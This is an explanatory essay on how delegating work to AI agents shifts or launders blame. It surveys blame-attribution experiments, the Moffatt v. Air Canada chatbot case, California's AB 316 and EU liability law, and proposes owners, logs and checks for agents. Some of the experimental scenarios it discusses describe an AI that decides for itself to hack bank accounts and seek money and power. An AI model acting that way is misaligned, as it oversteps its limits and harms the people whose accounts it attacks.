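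The human received between 7 and 14 points more responsibility when the other member was an AI rather than a colleague. In the first study, the human received 48 points alongside an AI and 41 alongside a colleague, so participants still gave the AI slightly more than half. In a later study, participants who read about a stranger gave that person about 65 points alongside an AI and between 51 and 54 alongside a colleague. In another, participants imagined being the employee themselves and took 59 points alongside an AI and 48 alongside a colleague, even though people usually prefer to pass responsibility on.

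Nyilasy and colleagues think people see an AI as working within limits set by others, which leaves the human as the one who could have acted differently. Differences in how independent the team members seemed explained a little under half of the effect in the study that measured this. Whether the AI seemed to have a mind did not explain it. The researchers did not register their predictions in advance, but the effect appeared in all four studies.

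The result is bad for the loan officer but may be good for the bank, because participants could not assign any responsibility to the employer that had put the officer and the AI together. If a real audience thinks the same way, the officer is in a moral crumple zone, and the bank escapes notice without anybody blaming the machine. The experiment therefore provides more evidence about an employee who works beside an AI than about the organisation that delegated to both.

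In the scenarios in Carro and Lagnado (2026), *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, an AI system itself hacked into people's bank accounts, and the researchers varied what its user had asked for. Around 160 people read one of the three versions and rated how much they blamed the user and the AI on separate 100-point scales.

| What the user asked for | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
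|---|---|---|
| To make money by hacking bank accounts | 87 | 47 |
| To make money, and the AI chose to hack | 50 | 74 |
| Neither, and the AI decided for itself to seek money and power | 49 | 73 |

A user who asked the AI only for money received 37 points less blame than one who asked for the crime. Part of this difference is fair, because wanting money is not wrong. But the dice players who set the dial to "maximize profit" gained the same advantage. Participants judged the user with a vague goal almost exactly as they judged the user whose AI had invented its own goal, so setting the AI to work seems to have counted for very little.

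The description of the machine mattered too. In a later experiment, Carro and Lagnado split the AI in the story into a language model that planned the hacking and a separate tool that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, blame for the user fell from 50 to 28, although the user had done nothing differently. Some of this large drop may reflect who took part, because the two versions were tested in separate experiments on different people. In an incident report, a company can truthfully describe its agent as a planner, a set of tools and a memory, which may make the person who switched it on look less important.

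Another version added a developer who had released the AI without testing its security. People again blamed the user less, even though this time the user had also left the AI unsupervised. Judgments of the AI hardly changed, so some responsibility seemed to shift from the user to the developer.

Carro and Lagnado also swapped the roles, so that an AI told a person to make money and the person chose to hack. Participants gave a person who hacked 94 points of blame, compared with 74 for an AI that hacked. They gave an AI that issued the vague instruction 26 points, about half what a human got for the same instruction. So people do not simply blame whoever is human or whoever acted last.

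None of the versions had one person instructing another, which would be the most direct test of whether a machine protects a delegator better than a human accomplice does. But Carro and Lagnado compare their results with earlier work by Cheung and colleagues, where both parties were human and people generally saw the one who carried out the act as its main cause. When an AI acted under explicit orders, participants saw the person who gave the orders as the main cause. Delegating by explicit instruction seems to protect a person less when the delegate is a machine, presumably because people think a human accomplice could have refused.

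### Where the AI's share of the blame goes

A court cannot make an AI pay, even when people blame it. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to that blame in a mock-juror experiment from November 2026. They gave 199 Americans two each of four invented cases. In one, somebody used a cloned voice to fake a kidnapping. In the others, an AI wrote a weight-loss plan that harmed a man with kidney problems, leaked an author's unpublished manuscript, or deleted a business's data.

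Participants first divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the company that ran the AI (the "deployer"), the user and the AI system. Then they learned that an AI is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and divided the 100% again among the other three. A final stage tested how legal rules for apportioning damages affected their answers.

Of the 190 participants who passed the comprehension checks in both cases, 69 (36%) blamed the AI in at least one. Participants blamed the AI in about a quarter of all judgments. They did so much more often in the cases of the manuscript (40%) and the deleted data (37%), where the researchers had written the scenario so that the company was one of the causes of the harm, than in the fake kidnapping (16%) and the weight-loss plan (10%), where they had not. How much participants blamed the AI was at most weakly related to how far they thought everyday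 AI systems could plan or feel.

Three participants who started from the same answer in the manuscript case illustrate where the AI's share went.

| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| First participant, without the AI | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Second participant, without the AI | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Third participant, without the AI | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

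The first participant gave the AI's share to the company. The second kept the other three shares in the same proportions, so each grew a little. The third more than doubled the victim's share and reduced the company's below what it had been when the AI could take some of the blame. If a court reduced the victim's compensation to match, the third participant's change would cost the victim $15,000 on a loss of $100,000.

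Nguyen and colleagues call this "blame leakage" and measure it in two ways. The first measure assumes that the company should absorb all the blame people placed on its AI. Under this measure, leakage occurred with the second and third participants and in 71 of the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI (73%). The second measure counts keeping the proportions the same as neutral, and leakage then occurred with only the third participant and in 26 of 95 judgments (27%). Blame shifted to the victim in 41% of the judgments by the first measure and in 14% by the second.

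The lower figure is better evidence that people shift blame, because the higher one depends on a view about who should pay. Nguyen and colleagues explain the arguments for making the company pay, such as that employers answer for their employees' wrongs, but they do not commit themselves to that view. Someone who rescales the shares may think that nobody in particular was responsible for the AI's part. The lower figure also amounts to only about 7% of all the judgments in the experiment, since most participants never blamed the AI. And because every participant went through the same two stages, nobody knows how many would have changed their answers on a second attempt without new information.

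The word "user" also covers people in different positions. In the manuscript case, the user was the delegator, an editor who had agreed to read the author's work and gave it to an AI instead. Blame that moved from the AI to him therefore went to somebody who had a duty to the author. Blame that moved to the victim is harder to defend, since the AI's mistakes do not make a victim more careless. In both cases the company gained, and it could do so without accusing anybody.

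### Why the findings conflict

The studies seem to give every possible answer to the same question, but they asked different ones.

| Study | Person judged | Compared with | Effect on that person's blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feier and colleagues | Somebody who let a program answer a puzzle | Somebody who answered it themselves | Fell slightly if the answer was wrong |
| Ozer and colleagues | A judge advised by an algorithm | A judge who decided alone | Did not fall |
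| Leib and colleagues | Somebody who followed selfish AI advice | Somebody who followed selfish human advice | No difference in punishment |
| Nyilasy and colleagues | An employee teamed with an AI | An employee teamed with a colleague | Rose by 7 to 14 points |
| Carro and Lagnado | A user whose AI chose to commit a crime | A user who ordered the crime | Fell by 37 points |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Victims and users of an AI | The same people while the AI could still take blame | Rose in some judgments |

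Much of the disagreement comes from what delegating to an AI agent is compared with. When a manager is choosing between an agent and a human clerk, the evidence on which would better protect her from blame favours neither or slightly favours the clerk. Only the experiment with puzzles favours the agent, and the difference there could be chance. When she is choosing between an agent and doing the work herself, she has more to gain from using the agent, particularly if she sets a goal and leaves the method to it.

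How much freedom the machine appears to have explains much of the remaining difference in blame. Nyilasy's participants read about an AI that processed loans in a workflow somebody else had designed, and they blamed the human rather than the AI. In Carro and Lagnado's second version, the AI picked its own method, and participants blamed it more than the user. This gives a delegator a reason to call an agent autonomous after something has gone wrong, even if she called it a tool when she bought it. An examiner could therefore check whether a firm's description of its agent changed around the date of the incident.

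The seriousness of the harm probably matters less. Nyilasy and colleagues compared a team that had falsified clients' finances with one that had only put wrong numbers on files, and the AI's presence raised the human's share of the blame by similar amounts (14 and 11 points). The kind of wrong may matter more. The puzzle experiment involved an honest mistake, and people may readily accept an excuse for one. The judge's job was to exercise judgment, and people whose role gives them clear responsibility seem to find it harder to pass the blame to any kind of adviser.

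In all of these experiments, the participants knew that a person had used the machine, and usually what that person had asked it to do. They were in the same position as the tenants who received the candid housing manager's letter. Tenants who are told only that "the system" assessed their flats do not know that the manager made a decision they could judge, so condition 4 holds for them but not for the participants. The experiments therefore test whether using a machine reduces blame when people know about the delegation, and they may understate how well laundering works when people don't. A direct test would give some participants only the official letter and others the full story, then ask both groups whom they blame.

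### When blaming the AI is useful

Not everyone who blames an AI has been misled by agency laundering. Someone might blame it as they would a faulty brake, to identify what failed and needs repair. Blaming the AI can also protect people who work with it. A loan officer who could not have spotted a model's bias is better off if auditors blame only the model than if they split the blame between the model and the officer.

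Some mock jurors assigned fault to the AI to criticise the company. One gave the AI 35% of the fault for the deleted data and added that it could delete files only if the company's settings allowed it. Another, who had to reassign the AI's share, wrote that "its creator should bear the burden" if a machine cannot. In 26 of the 97 judgments that blamed the AI, jurors moved almost all of its share to the company when they could no longer assign any to the AI. Ozer's respondents likewise blamed the algorithm without excusing the judge. Blaming an AI becomes scapegoating when it leads people to demand less of someone who should answer for the harm, and in the experiments it often didn't.

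People sometimes blame the delegator less when a machine did the work. One juror, who had read that the company ran the AI, gave the AI 65% of the fault for the deleted data and saw no reason to blame the company separately, since it "wasn't directly involved in the deletion". Anger at a machine can also fall on people who had no part in the harm. Feier and colleagues recount that after the fatal Uber crash in Tempe, people in Arizona attacked self-driving cars and harassed their passengers. They link this to what Danaher calls a "retribution gap", in which people want to punish somebody for a harm but cannot find a suitable person.

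## How the law treats the excuse that the AI acted on its own

Mock jurors sometimes gave an AI part of the blame, but a real court cannot make an AI pay anything. A company that argues its AI acted alone is therefore asking the judge to leave the victim with the loss. Judges and legislators have mostly rejected this argument, but they have kept other defences, some of which come close to it.

### Air Canada's chatbot

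In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot answered that people who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It linked to a page on the same website which said that the reduction could not be claimed after travel. Moffatt paid the full fare from Vancouver to Toronto and back, applied for the reduction within a week, and did not get it.

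Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers decided the case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives – including a chatbot", but did not explain why. Rivers wrote that the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The phrase "separate legal entity" is his summary of the argument, though people have since quoted it as the airline's own words.

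Air Canada's argument would probably have failed even if the chatbot had been a person, since employers are ordinarily responsible for what their staff tell customers at work. Rivers replied that the chatbot was just part of the website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. He ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, which included C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees.

The tribunal ruled for Moffatt because Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. The evidence for this was thin, partly because the airline did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it was. The tribunal did not hold that a company must pay whenever its chatbot is wrong, so a company that could show careful testing might still escape liability for a wrong answer. Sookman (2024), in a commentary also titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, describes the decision as an incremental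 step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. As a small-claims ruling, it does not bind other courts.

A company can also accept the consequences without a tribunal. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, mention an entrepreneur whose software quoted customers the wrong prices. He honoured the prices and kept testing the software.

### California's ban on the excuse

A California law known as AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars this excuse. Under section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI may not assert "that the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The rule would also apply to private individuals, such as the operator of MJ Rathbun, if somebody sued them in California.

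Before the vote, the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses told senators in *AB 316* (2025) that no defendant was known to have succeeded with the defence that an AI acted on its own. Its only example of an attempt was the Air Canada case, which is not Californian. The bill was therefore preventive. The Assembly passed its version by 70 votes to 1.

The law leaves a defendant free to use:

- any other affirmative defence, meaning a reason why the defendant should not be liable even if the plaintiff's allegations are true;
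- evidence about causation, for example that the harm would have happened without the AI;
- evidence about foreseeability, meaning whether the defendant could have expected the harm;
- evidence that some other person or company was partly at fault.

The technology industry group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce worried that judges might read the bill as excluding all evidence about an AI system. A September 2025 amendment clarified that defendants could still present such evidence.

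Suppose the housing office is in California and a tenant who fell ill in a damp flat sues it. The manager may not argue in her defense that the agent ranked his flat low on its own. She may argue that a pipe burst after the inspections, so a better ranking would have changed nothing, or that the seller hid a fault in the agent. She may also argue that she could not have foreseen the agent's mistake, which comes closest to the banned excuse. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection warned in its analysis of *AB 316* (2025) that courts may struggle with foreseeability when a system behaves in ways its developers and users could not predict.

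The plea "I could not have foreseen it" differs from "the agent did it" because it is about the manager, not the machine. The tenant can therefore dispute it by pointing out that she never tried the agent on last winter's letters. Courts also tend to ask whether a defendant could have foreseen the general kind of harm, not its exact course, and anybody could foresee that the agent would miss some dangerous flats. The defence is stronger when an agent does something nobody had reason to expect, such as breaking into another organisation's computers while ranking letters.

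The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted", which seems right. AB 316 does not itself make anyone liable, so the tenant still has to prove that the manager was careless and that her carelessness harmed him. It also applies only in lawsuits, so the confident manager can keep writing to tenants that the system examined their flats, and a tenant who believes her has no reason to sue.

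### Dividing the fault in Colorado

When one company builds an AI system and another uses it, each can blame the other. A 2026 Colorado law, which replaced the state's earlier AI Act, divides responsibility between developers and deployers in proportion to each one's fault. According to Nguyen and colleagues, this rule applies to claims under state antidiscrimination law over important decisions that automated technology materially influenced.

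For example, a vendor trains a hiring tool on the records of a mostly male workforce, and an employer ignores the vendor's advice to check the results. A rejected applicant loses $100,000, and the court puts 40% of the fault on the vendor and 60% on the employer. Under a rule that each pays only its own share, she collects just $60,000 if the vendor is bankrupt. Under joint and several liability, another common American rule, she could collect the full $100,000 from the employer. Nguyen and colleagues suggest applying that rule to those who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care, because their mock jurors sometimes shifted an AI's share of the blame to the victim.

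Dividing the fault between vendor and employer gives each a motive to expose the other. The vendor will produce the warnings it sent, and the employer will produce the vendor's sales promises, all of which the applicant would have struggled to get. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, argue that AI providers and users need contracts to settle who bears which losses. Such contracts make business sense, but companies that have agreed beforehand who will pay have less reason to argue in public about who was at fault.

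### European and British law

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people who sue over an AI system under ordinary fault rules. It would have let courts order the providers and users of high-risk systems to disclose evidence and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had led to what the system did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. People harmed by a company's use of an AI agent therefore depend mostly on the fault rules of each member state.

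The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI, as a product. The maker of a defective product has to pay for the harm it causes, even if the maker was not careless. When judges decide whether a product is defective, they have to consider the effect of its ability to keep learning after the sale. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. European legislators therefore decided that the maker should pay even in cases like Matthias's galloping robot pet, where he thought nobody could fairly be held responsible.

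A maker's main defence is that scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, although member states may exclude this defence in some circumstances. Courts can order a maker to disclose evidence, and must presume the product defective if the maker does not comply.

The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of private data. It does not cover purely financial loss or discrimination, so neither Moffatt nor a rejected job applicant could use it. It also applies mainly to makers. A tenant who fell ill might have a claim against the seller of the ranking agent if he could show that a defect in the agent caused his illness. His claim against the housing office would fall under ordinary national law.

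Since April 2025, the UK's consumer regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority, has been able to decide for itself that a business has broken consumer law and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. The ban on misleading customers has no exception for statements that a machine composed. A regulator can also demand documents before anybody has sued, which helps people who do not know they have a complaint.

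### The limits of agency law

Agency law covers cases in which one person, the principal, gives another, the agent, authority to act on the principal's behalf. Agents in this sense include estate agents and company officers. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) uses agency law to analyse AI agents but does not claim that it applies to them directly. American lawyers generally think that a program cannot be a legal agent. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, describes programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them".

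Kolt argues that the usual ways of controlling an agent were designed for humans. One is to give the agent an incentive to serve the principal, such as a share of the profits. An AI agent has no use for money, and one designed to want it would have interests that conflict with its principal's. AI agents also often fail through incompetence rather than disloyalty. For example, offering a bonus to a chatbot that misstates a policy to a customer would not make it more accurate.

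Principals also monitor their agents, but AI agents may work too fast and on too large a scale for people to follow, and their actions can be hard to predict. Kolt adds that relying on human overseers undermines the reason for using an agent. Other AI systems could do the monitoring, but they may fail in the same ways. A principal can fire a human agent, sue them or ruin their reputation when something goes wrong, but these penalties are unlikely to deter a program.

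A principal's liability for an agent's wrongs depends partly on how much control the principal had, which is why a firm is usually liable for its employees' wrongs but often not for an independent contractor's. Kolt's most important point for laundering is that a judge who applied this test to AI agents would reward a firm for supervising them less. Kolt takes this argument from the philosopher Matthew Oliver, who warns that operators could avoid liability "by failing to control the AI programs they operate". MJ Rathbun's operator told the agent not to ask before responding to people, and under this test that instruction would count in the operator's favour. Gabison and Xian assume that the principal has enough control to be liable, which such an operator would dispute.

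Kolt prefers to ask who could have prevented the harm and who has the means to put it right. He also finds a better model within agency law, where a principal is liable for carelessness in choosing, training or supervising an agent. A court applying a similar rule to AI would examine the delegator's own decisions, asking, for example, why the housing manager bought this agent and what she did to test it. The agent's independence would then be a reason to expect more care from her. The rule covers only foreseeable harm, and Kolt doubts that this limit suits systems whose behaviour is so hard to predict.

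Desai and Riedl agree that judges should not apply agency law directly to AI agents, which they regard as software. They use agency law as a list of harms to prevent, and they are more optimistic than Kolt about preventing them with existing technical tools, such as the interfaces an agent must use to place orders or make payments. Both positions leave the delegator answerable, so a judge who followed either would have no reason to accept Air Canada's argument.

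The legal routes differ in what they bring to light as well as in who pays.

| Route | Who may have to pay | Excuse that remains | What the case may bring out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence, as in *Moffatt* | The company that used the AI | It took reasonable care | How the company chose and tested the AI |
| A Californian lawsuit under AB 316 | Whoever developed, modified or used the AI | The harm was unforeseeable, or somebody else was at fault | What the defendant knew or could have known |
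| A Colorado discrimination claim | The developer and the deployer | The other company was more at fault | Each company's evidence against the other |
| EU product liability | Mainly the maker | Nobody could have discovered the defect at the time | How the product behaves |

Strict liability makes it easier for victims to get compensation because they don't have to prove that the defendant was careless. But the case may then end without anyone asking why the defendant went ahead. A negligence claim is harder to win, but the two sides argue about the reasons for the decision. Legislators who want both easy compensation and an explanation may need to combine strict liability with a separate duty to explain.

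### Paying without giving an account

Suppose that the insurer whose reviewers spend 84 seconds on each claim loses a lawsuit every month. It pays promptly, perhaps because damages are cheaper than hiring more reviewers, and keeps telling customers that a trained specialist reviews every decision. It legally owes nothing more to the customers who sued. But it is still laundering its agency, because its other customers still believe that someone considered their claims carefully, and the head of claims has not explained why the work is arranged this way.

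An account has to state reasons and intentions, which a payment does not do. Companies often settle claims while denying wrongdoing, and a careful maker can owe damages under the European directive without being to blame. A delegator can also owe an account but no money, like the candid housing manager whose agent happened to rank every flat correctly.

Air Canada gave Moffatt a fuller account before the legal proceedings than during them. In February 2023 a representative admitted by email that the chatbot had used "misleading words", and said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. The airline also offered a $200 coupon, which Moffatt did not accept. Before the tribunal, it argued that Moffatt had not followed the proper procedure and could have found the correct information elsewhere on the website. It also made the argument about agents and servants without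 explaining it, relied on a contract it did not produce, and denied every allegation in general terms. This was probably not agency laundering, since everybody could see whose chatbot it was and the excuse deceived nobody. But although the tribunal ordered the airline to pay Moffatt most of the money, the decision does not explain why the airline let a chatbot answer questions about refunds, or whether anybody had compared its answers with the policy page.

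Disclosure can supply some of the evidence of why a company trusted an AI agent. If a court orders the company to hand over its business case and its emails with the vendor, the claimant gets much of what an examiner would look for. Moffatt had only a screenshot and some correspondence. When Air Canada gave no evidence of what the reduced fare would have been, Rivers inferred that any such evidence would not have helped the airline, and accepted Moffatt's figure. Similarly, if a company cannot produce any evidence of why it trusted an agent, a judge might infer that it had no good reason.

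Kolt favours logs of what an agent does and identifiers that mark its involvement. These would help establish who ran an agent and how a harm came about, but they do not record why somebody chose to use it. Some agents also write out their reasoning as they work, but Kolt notes that this text may not reflect how they operate. Even if it did, it would explain the agent's choices, not the delegator's.

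At a hearing, people can ask a second question when the first answer is inadequate. Rivers decided the case on written evidence, which was reasonable for a claim of $880, but it meant that nobody could press the airline on why it thought it was not liable. Hearings can also draw out an account when no court has found anybody liable, as OpenAI's evidence to the Australian committee showed. However, the answers may still be incomplete, and although the *Loomis* ruling relies on judges to give their own reasons, it cannot ensure that those reasons are the real ones. Questioners also need to know which decision to ask about, and the confident manager's tenants would not know that.

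## How an organisation can delegate and still answer for the work

Courts and examiners usually get involved after something has gone wrong. By then an organisation may be unable to explain why it relied on an agent, because nobody wrote down the reasons or kept the evidence. It can prevent this by making a few decisions before the agent starts work. It should first examine its own motives, because an organisation that wants an agent partly as an excuse will probably set it up to provide a good excuse.

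### Delegating to avoid blame

The political scientist Christopher Hood starts *The Blame Game* (2010) from the premise that politicians and bureaucrats care mainly about avoiding blame. They can try to win the argument or change the subject, put somebody else formally in charge, or choose policies that leave less to criticise. An AI agent could help with all of these. The housing manager could have an agent rank tenants' letters, pick the product most other cities use so nobody can call her choice eccentric, and talk about its technology when tenants complain.

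Mitchell (2021), in *Principals, agents and passing the buck*, argues that leaders delegate both for efficiency and to manage blame, and that the accepted accounts of delegation are therefore incomplete. Hinterleitner and Sager (2016) distinguish between anticipating blame and reacting to it. The chair at Cheese State anticipated blame when she picked her committee, whereas Jason Kwon was reacting when he called the Medicare breach accidental. Journalists mostly see reactions, because organisations prepare in purchasing meetings that nobody reports.

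Direct evidence that organisations buy algorithms or hire consultants to deflect blame is hard to find, because few managers would admit to it and a consultant hired partly for cover may still write a useful report. The indirect evidence is mixed. Kentucky's judges seem to have expected some protection from an algorithm's recommendation, but *Me and the Other. Why we can’t blame the algorithm?*, from Poznań University of Economics and Business, describes three experiments that point the other way. More than 400 managers decided whether to use sensitive personal information about job candidates. They took more responsibility for a possible ethical violation when an algorithm had recommended it than when the human resources department had. The difference disappeared when the choice was morally neutral.

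A manager who only wants to avoid blame might therefore be better off using a consultant than an algorithm. But those managers were accepting responsibility privately, and a manager who feels responsible can still write to tenants that the system decided. The evidence is a reason for an organisation to check whether it is delegating to avoid blame, but not for outsiders to assume that it is.

### When only one of the motives is respectable

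Suppose the housing manager has good grounds to think that the agent will find more dangerous flats than a lottery would, but she also looks forward to telling angry tenants that a system ranked them. Her wish for an excuse does not make the agent any worse at ranking, so her decision to use the agent may be justified. But if that wish also affected what she did, an account of her decision that mentions only the dangerous flats is inadequate.

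The manager can find out whether a wish to avoid blame affected her choices by asking, for each one, whether she would have made it if nobody could ever blame her. She would still have used an agent, but she might not have bought the version that returns only a list, or set the logs to be deleted after a week. The wish to avoid blame probably affects such details most, so a manager can honestly defend the purchase but have no good defence of the settings. If the motive changed none of her choices, tenants lose little when her letter leaves it out.

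Fear of blame can also make people more careful. Massey, reviewing Hood's book, notes that it explores both positive and negative effects of a blame culture. A manager who expects hard questions may test the agent on last winter's letters so that she can answer them. An organisation cannot rid its managers of this fear and does not have to, but it needs to make careful work a better protection than ignorance.

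### Writing down the reasons

Before the agent starts, whoever chose it should write a dated note that gives the aim, the alternatives, and the reasons for expecting the agent to do better than the simplest alternative. The note should include any wish to avoid blame. Others can then compare later accounts of the decision with the note, and a manager who notices while writing it that she has no good reasons may decide not to use the agent.

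One objection to recording the reasons for delegation is that nobody will write "we want an excuse". The organisation's lawyers would advise against it, because a claimant could use the note in court. In California the excuse would fail as a defence, because AB 316 bars defendants from arguing that the AI acted on its own. Managers may also be sincerely unaware of the motive. In Hüholt and Szech's experiments, participants thought slightly better of the AI when they had a real decision to hand to it.

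An organisation can avoid much of this difficulty by asking the manager what outsiders will find harder to discover once the agent is in use. This is a factual question, so she can answer it without confessing to anything. For the bare list, the answer is "why each flat got its rank", and she then has to write down what the office gets in return. Someone with nothing to gain from the purchase, such as a tenants' representative, should read the answer before she signs.

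### Refusing, limiting or openly accepting the task

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose that a delegator should hand over a task only if somebody can verify the outcome precisely. If nobody can, the delegator should keep splitting the task until an existing check, such as an automated test, can verify each part. They call this "contract-first decomposition".

The rule would improve part of the housing office's task. Looking up a flat's repair history is a separate step, and a clerk can compare a sample of the agent's answers with the files. But judging which flats are dangerous can't be split into checkable steps in the same way, since every fact the agent used could be right and the ranking still bad. Applied strictly, the rule would forbid the ranking and leave the office with a lottery, which would probably find fewer dangerous flats. Being able to verify everything doesn't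 seem worth that loss.

Refusing to delegate makes more sense where a person is owed reasons specific to her case, as in criminal sentencing, or where an unnoticed error would do irreversible harm. But the people the agent would have helped then get nothing.

The manager could also limit what the agent decides. Her two clerks can read about 840 letters a week (70 hours at five minutes a letter), so in the first five weeks they could read 4,200 of the 12,000, chosen by the agent. Inspectors would spend the first week visiting the 50 flats the agent ranked highest, and after that would visit flats the clerks had picked. The manager should hide the agent's ranks from the clerks, who might otherwise just follow them. The reading would take the clerks 350 hours, and nobody would read the other 7,800 letters. But for 250 of the 300 visits, a clerk who had read the letter could explain the choice,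 and a family that narrowly missed a visit could ask the clerk about it.

The candid manager accepted the task openly. This is defensible when she has some grounds for trusting the agent and can say what she gave up by not limiting it.

An organisation can also misjudge which of its tasks it can check. Dissanayake and colleagues found that people who missed flaws in an agent's code had usually run tests and inspected outputs, but these checks could not have revealed the flaw, and sometimes people misread the evidence they had. The housing office would make the same mistake if a clerk confirmed that the list contained 12,000 flats and no duplicates, because a terrible ranking would pass both checks. Before counting a task as checkable, the manager should ask what her check would show if the work were wrong.

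### Naming somebody who can stop the agent

Each task needs a person who answers for it and can stop it. Emma Wiles, an economist at Boston University, gives the rule in HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*: "Every agent is owned by a person". The owner should be whoever set the agent's goal or approved its budget, because the technician who maintains the software can explain how it works but not why the office uses it.

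Mateescu's *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI* requires people to decide explicitly what an agent may do and to be able to withdraw that authority later. He warns that authority can otherwise come from default settings or from consent to generic terms. For example, an office agent that drafts letters can easily start sending them after an update, without anyone remembering having allowed it. If the agent has a named owner, that person has to approve the change.

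Organisations usually fail here by naming an owner who has no power. People Managing People's *Who Gets to Disagree With the Model?* describes organisations that put an executive's name next to "AI governance" on a chart but have no evidence that the executive has real authority. If something goes wrong, that executive may become a moral crumple zone, blamed for a system she could not control. An organisation can test the owner's power by having her stop the agent for a day without notice. If the work cannot continue, perhaps because the clerks who used to do it have left, then she can stop the agent only by causing a worse problem, and her colleagues will press her not to.

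Keeping a fallback costs money. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that delegators occasionally give people work that an agent could do more cheaply, so that those people keep the skill to judge it. A finance director will see this as waste, especially in a year when little goes wrong.

Even a powerful owner may not check the work closely. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* reports research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who found that as AI systems become more reliable, organisations may find it harder and more expensive to motivate people to oversee them. Somebody who has checked a thousand correct decisions has little reason to expect a mistake in the next one. *Delegation and Verification under AI* models workers who spend time and effort on checking while their employer judges only results. Some of them rationally delegate too much and check too little. The owner should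 therefore set the amount of checking and give people paid time for it, so that they don't have to choose between checking and finishing their other work.

### Calling the agent an employee

Some companies instead treat the agent itself as a member of staff. *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,261 managers in finance and human resources. About 31% said their leaders presented AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% said their organisation listed AI agents on its organisational or workflow charts. In Krass's *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, a manager describes an agent called Kevin. When there is an error, people there ask, "Why did Kevin make a mistake?"

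Leaders have reasons for doing this besides avoiding blame. Kropp, Bedard and colleagues report that leaders expect it to make the technology feel less foreign to workers, or want to show investors and customers how ambitious the company is about AI.

Wiles and colleagues also ran the experiment mentioned earlier, in which managers looked for errors in documents attributed to an AI tool, an AI employee or a human colleague. The AI employee was said to have reported to the manager for six months and to appear on the department's organisation chart.

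Of the 857 managers, 813 passed an attention check. The label mattered mainly to managers whose organisations already listed AI agents on a chart.

| Managers whose organisations list AI agents | Told "AI tool" | Told "AI employee" |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the errors they found | 37% | About 30% |
| Asked for a second reviewer when asking could cost them money | 50% | About 72% |
| Responsibility they assigned to themselves | 51% | About 42% |
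| Responsibility they assigned to the AI | 19% | About 27% |

The same pattern did not appear with a human author's name, so trust in a subordinate does not fully explain it. Wiles and colleagues think the managers treated the AI employee as something between a tool and a colleague. The managers felt less responsible for its work, although nobody can discipline or sue it.

These figures are uncertain. If managers from organisations with AI agents on a chart returned for the experiment at the same rate as the others, only about 190 took part, or some 60 for each story. The researchers could not randomly assign managers to such organisations, which tend to be larger and are more often in technology, though they found that neither size nor industry reproduced the pattern. The shifts in responsibility are the least certain results. The public part of the registration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior*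 (Bedard, 2026), does not mention charts, and the full analysis plan is not public, so outsiders can't tell whether the researchers chose this subgroup in advance.

The second row can also be read more kindly than the researchers read it. Matthew Kropp of the Boston Consulting Group (BCG), who led the research with Wiles, calls the behaviour "passing the buck" in Rogelberg (2026), *Adding AI ’employees’ is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*. But the experiment paid managers to ask for a second reviewer if they had found fewer than half of the errors, and penalised them for asking if they had found more. In these organisations, managers who had heard about an AI employee made the choice that paid more about 17 percentage points more often than those who had heard about a tool. They did worse work, and many were right to ask for help, though the company would still have to pay for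 the second review.

Three of the four authors worked at BCG's research institute, and BCG advises companies on adopting AI. That interest might have made them less critical of the technology, but they published a warning. BCG's summary and Rogelberg's article leave out that the results hold only for organisations with AI agents on an organisation chart.

The experiment matters for laundering because a firm could mislead its own staff before it misleads any customer. A manager who believes Kevin made the mistake will sincerely tell a supplier so. The firm would gain little from the label, which did not make managers significantly more willing to adopt AI. The managers also missed most of the errors under every label, so removing Kevin from the chart will not make a sham review genuine.

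### Agents that hire other agents

An agent may pass parts of its task to other agents, which may pass parts on again. Tomašev and colleagues include the transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability in their definition of good delegation, but they do not mean that the delegator is then free of them. In their scheme, if A delegates to B and B to C, B has to check C's work and sign a statement that it did so. A checks B's own work and also checks that B verified C's. If C's error costs A money, A holds B liable, even though C made the error, and B can then pursue C.

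A person at the top of a long chain of delegation cannot audit every agent below. One proposal is to add "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the human for fresh authority. The proposal also includes a permanent record of who delegated what to whom.

This is a sensible way to prevent failures that no one answers for, but an agent that accepts liability can pay only with money that a person or company has set aside for it. Each firebreak therefore needs a person or company that is legally liable. If the housing office's agent hires another agent to read photographs, the contract should name the company that will pay for the second agent's errors.

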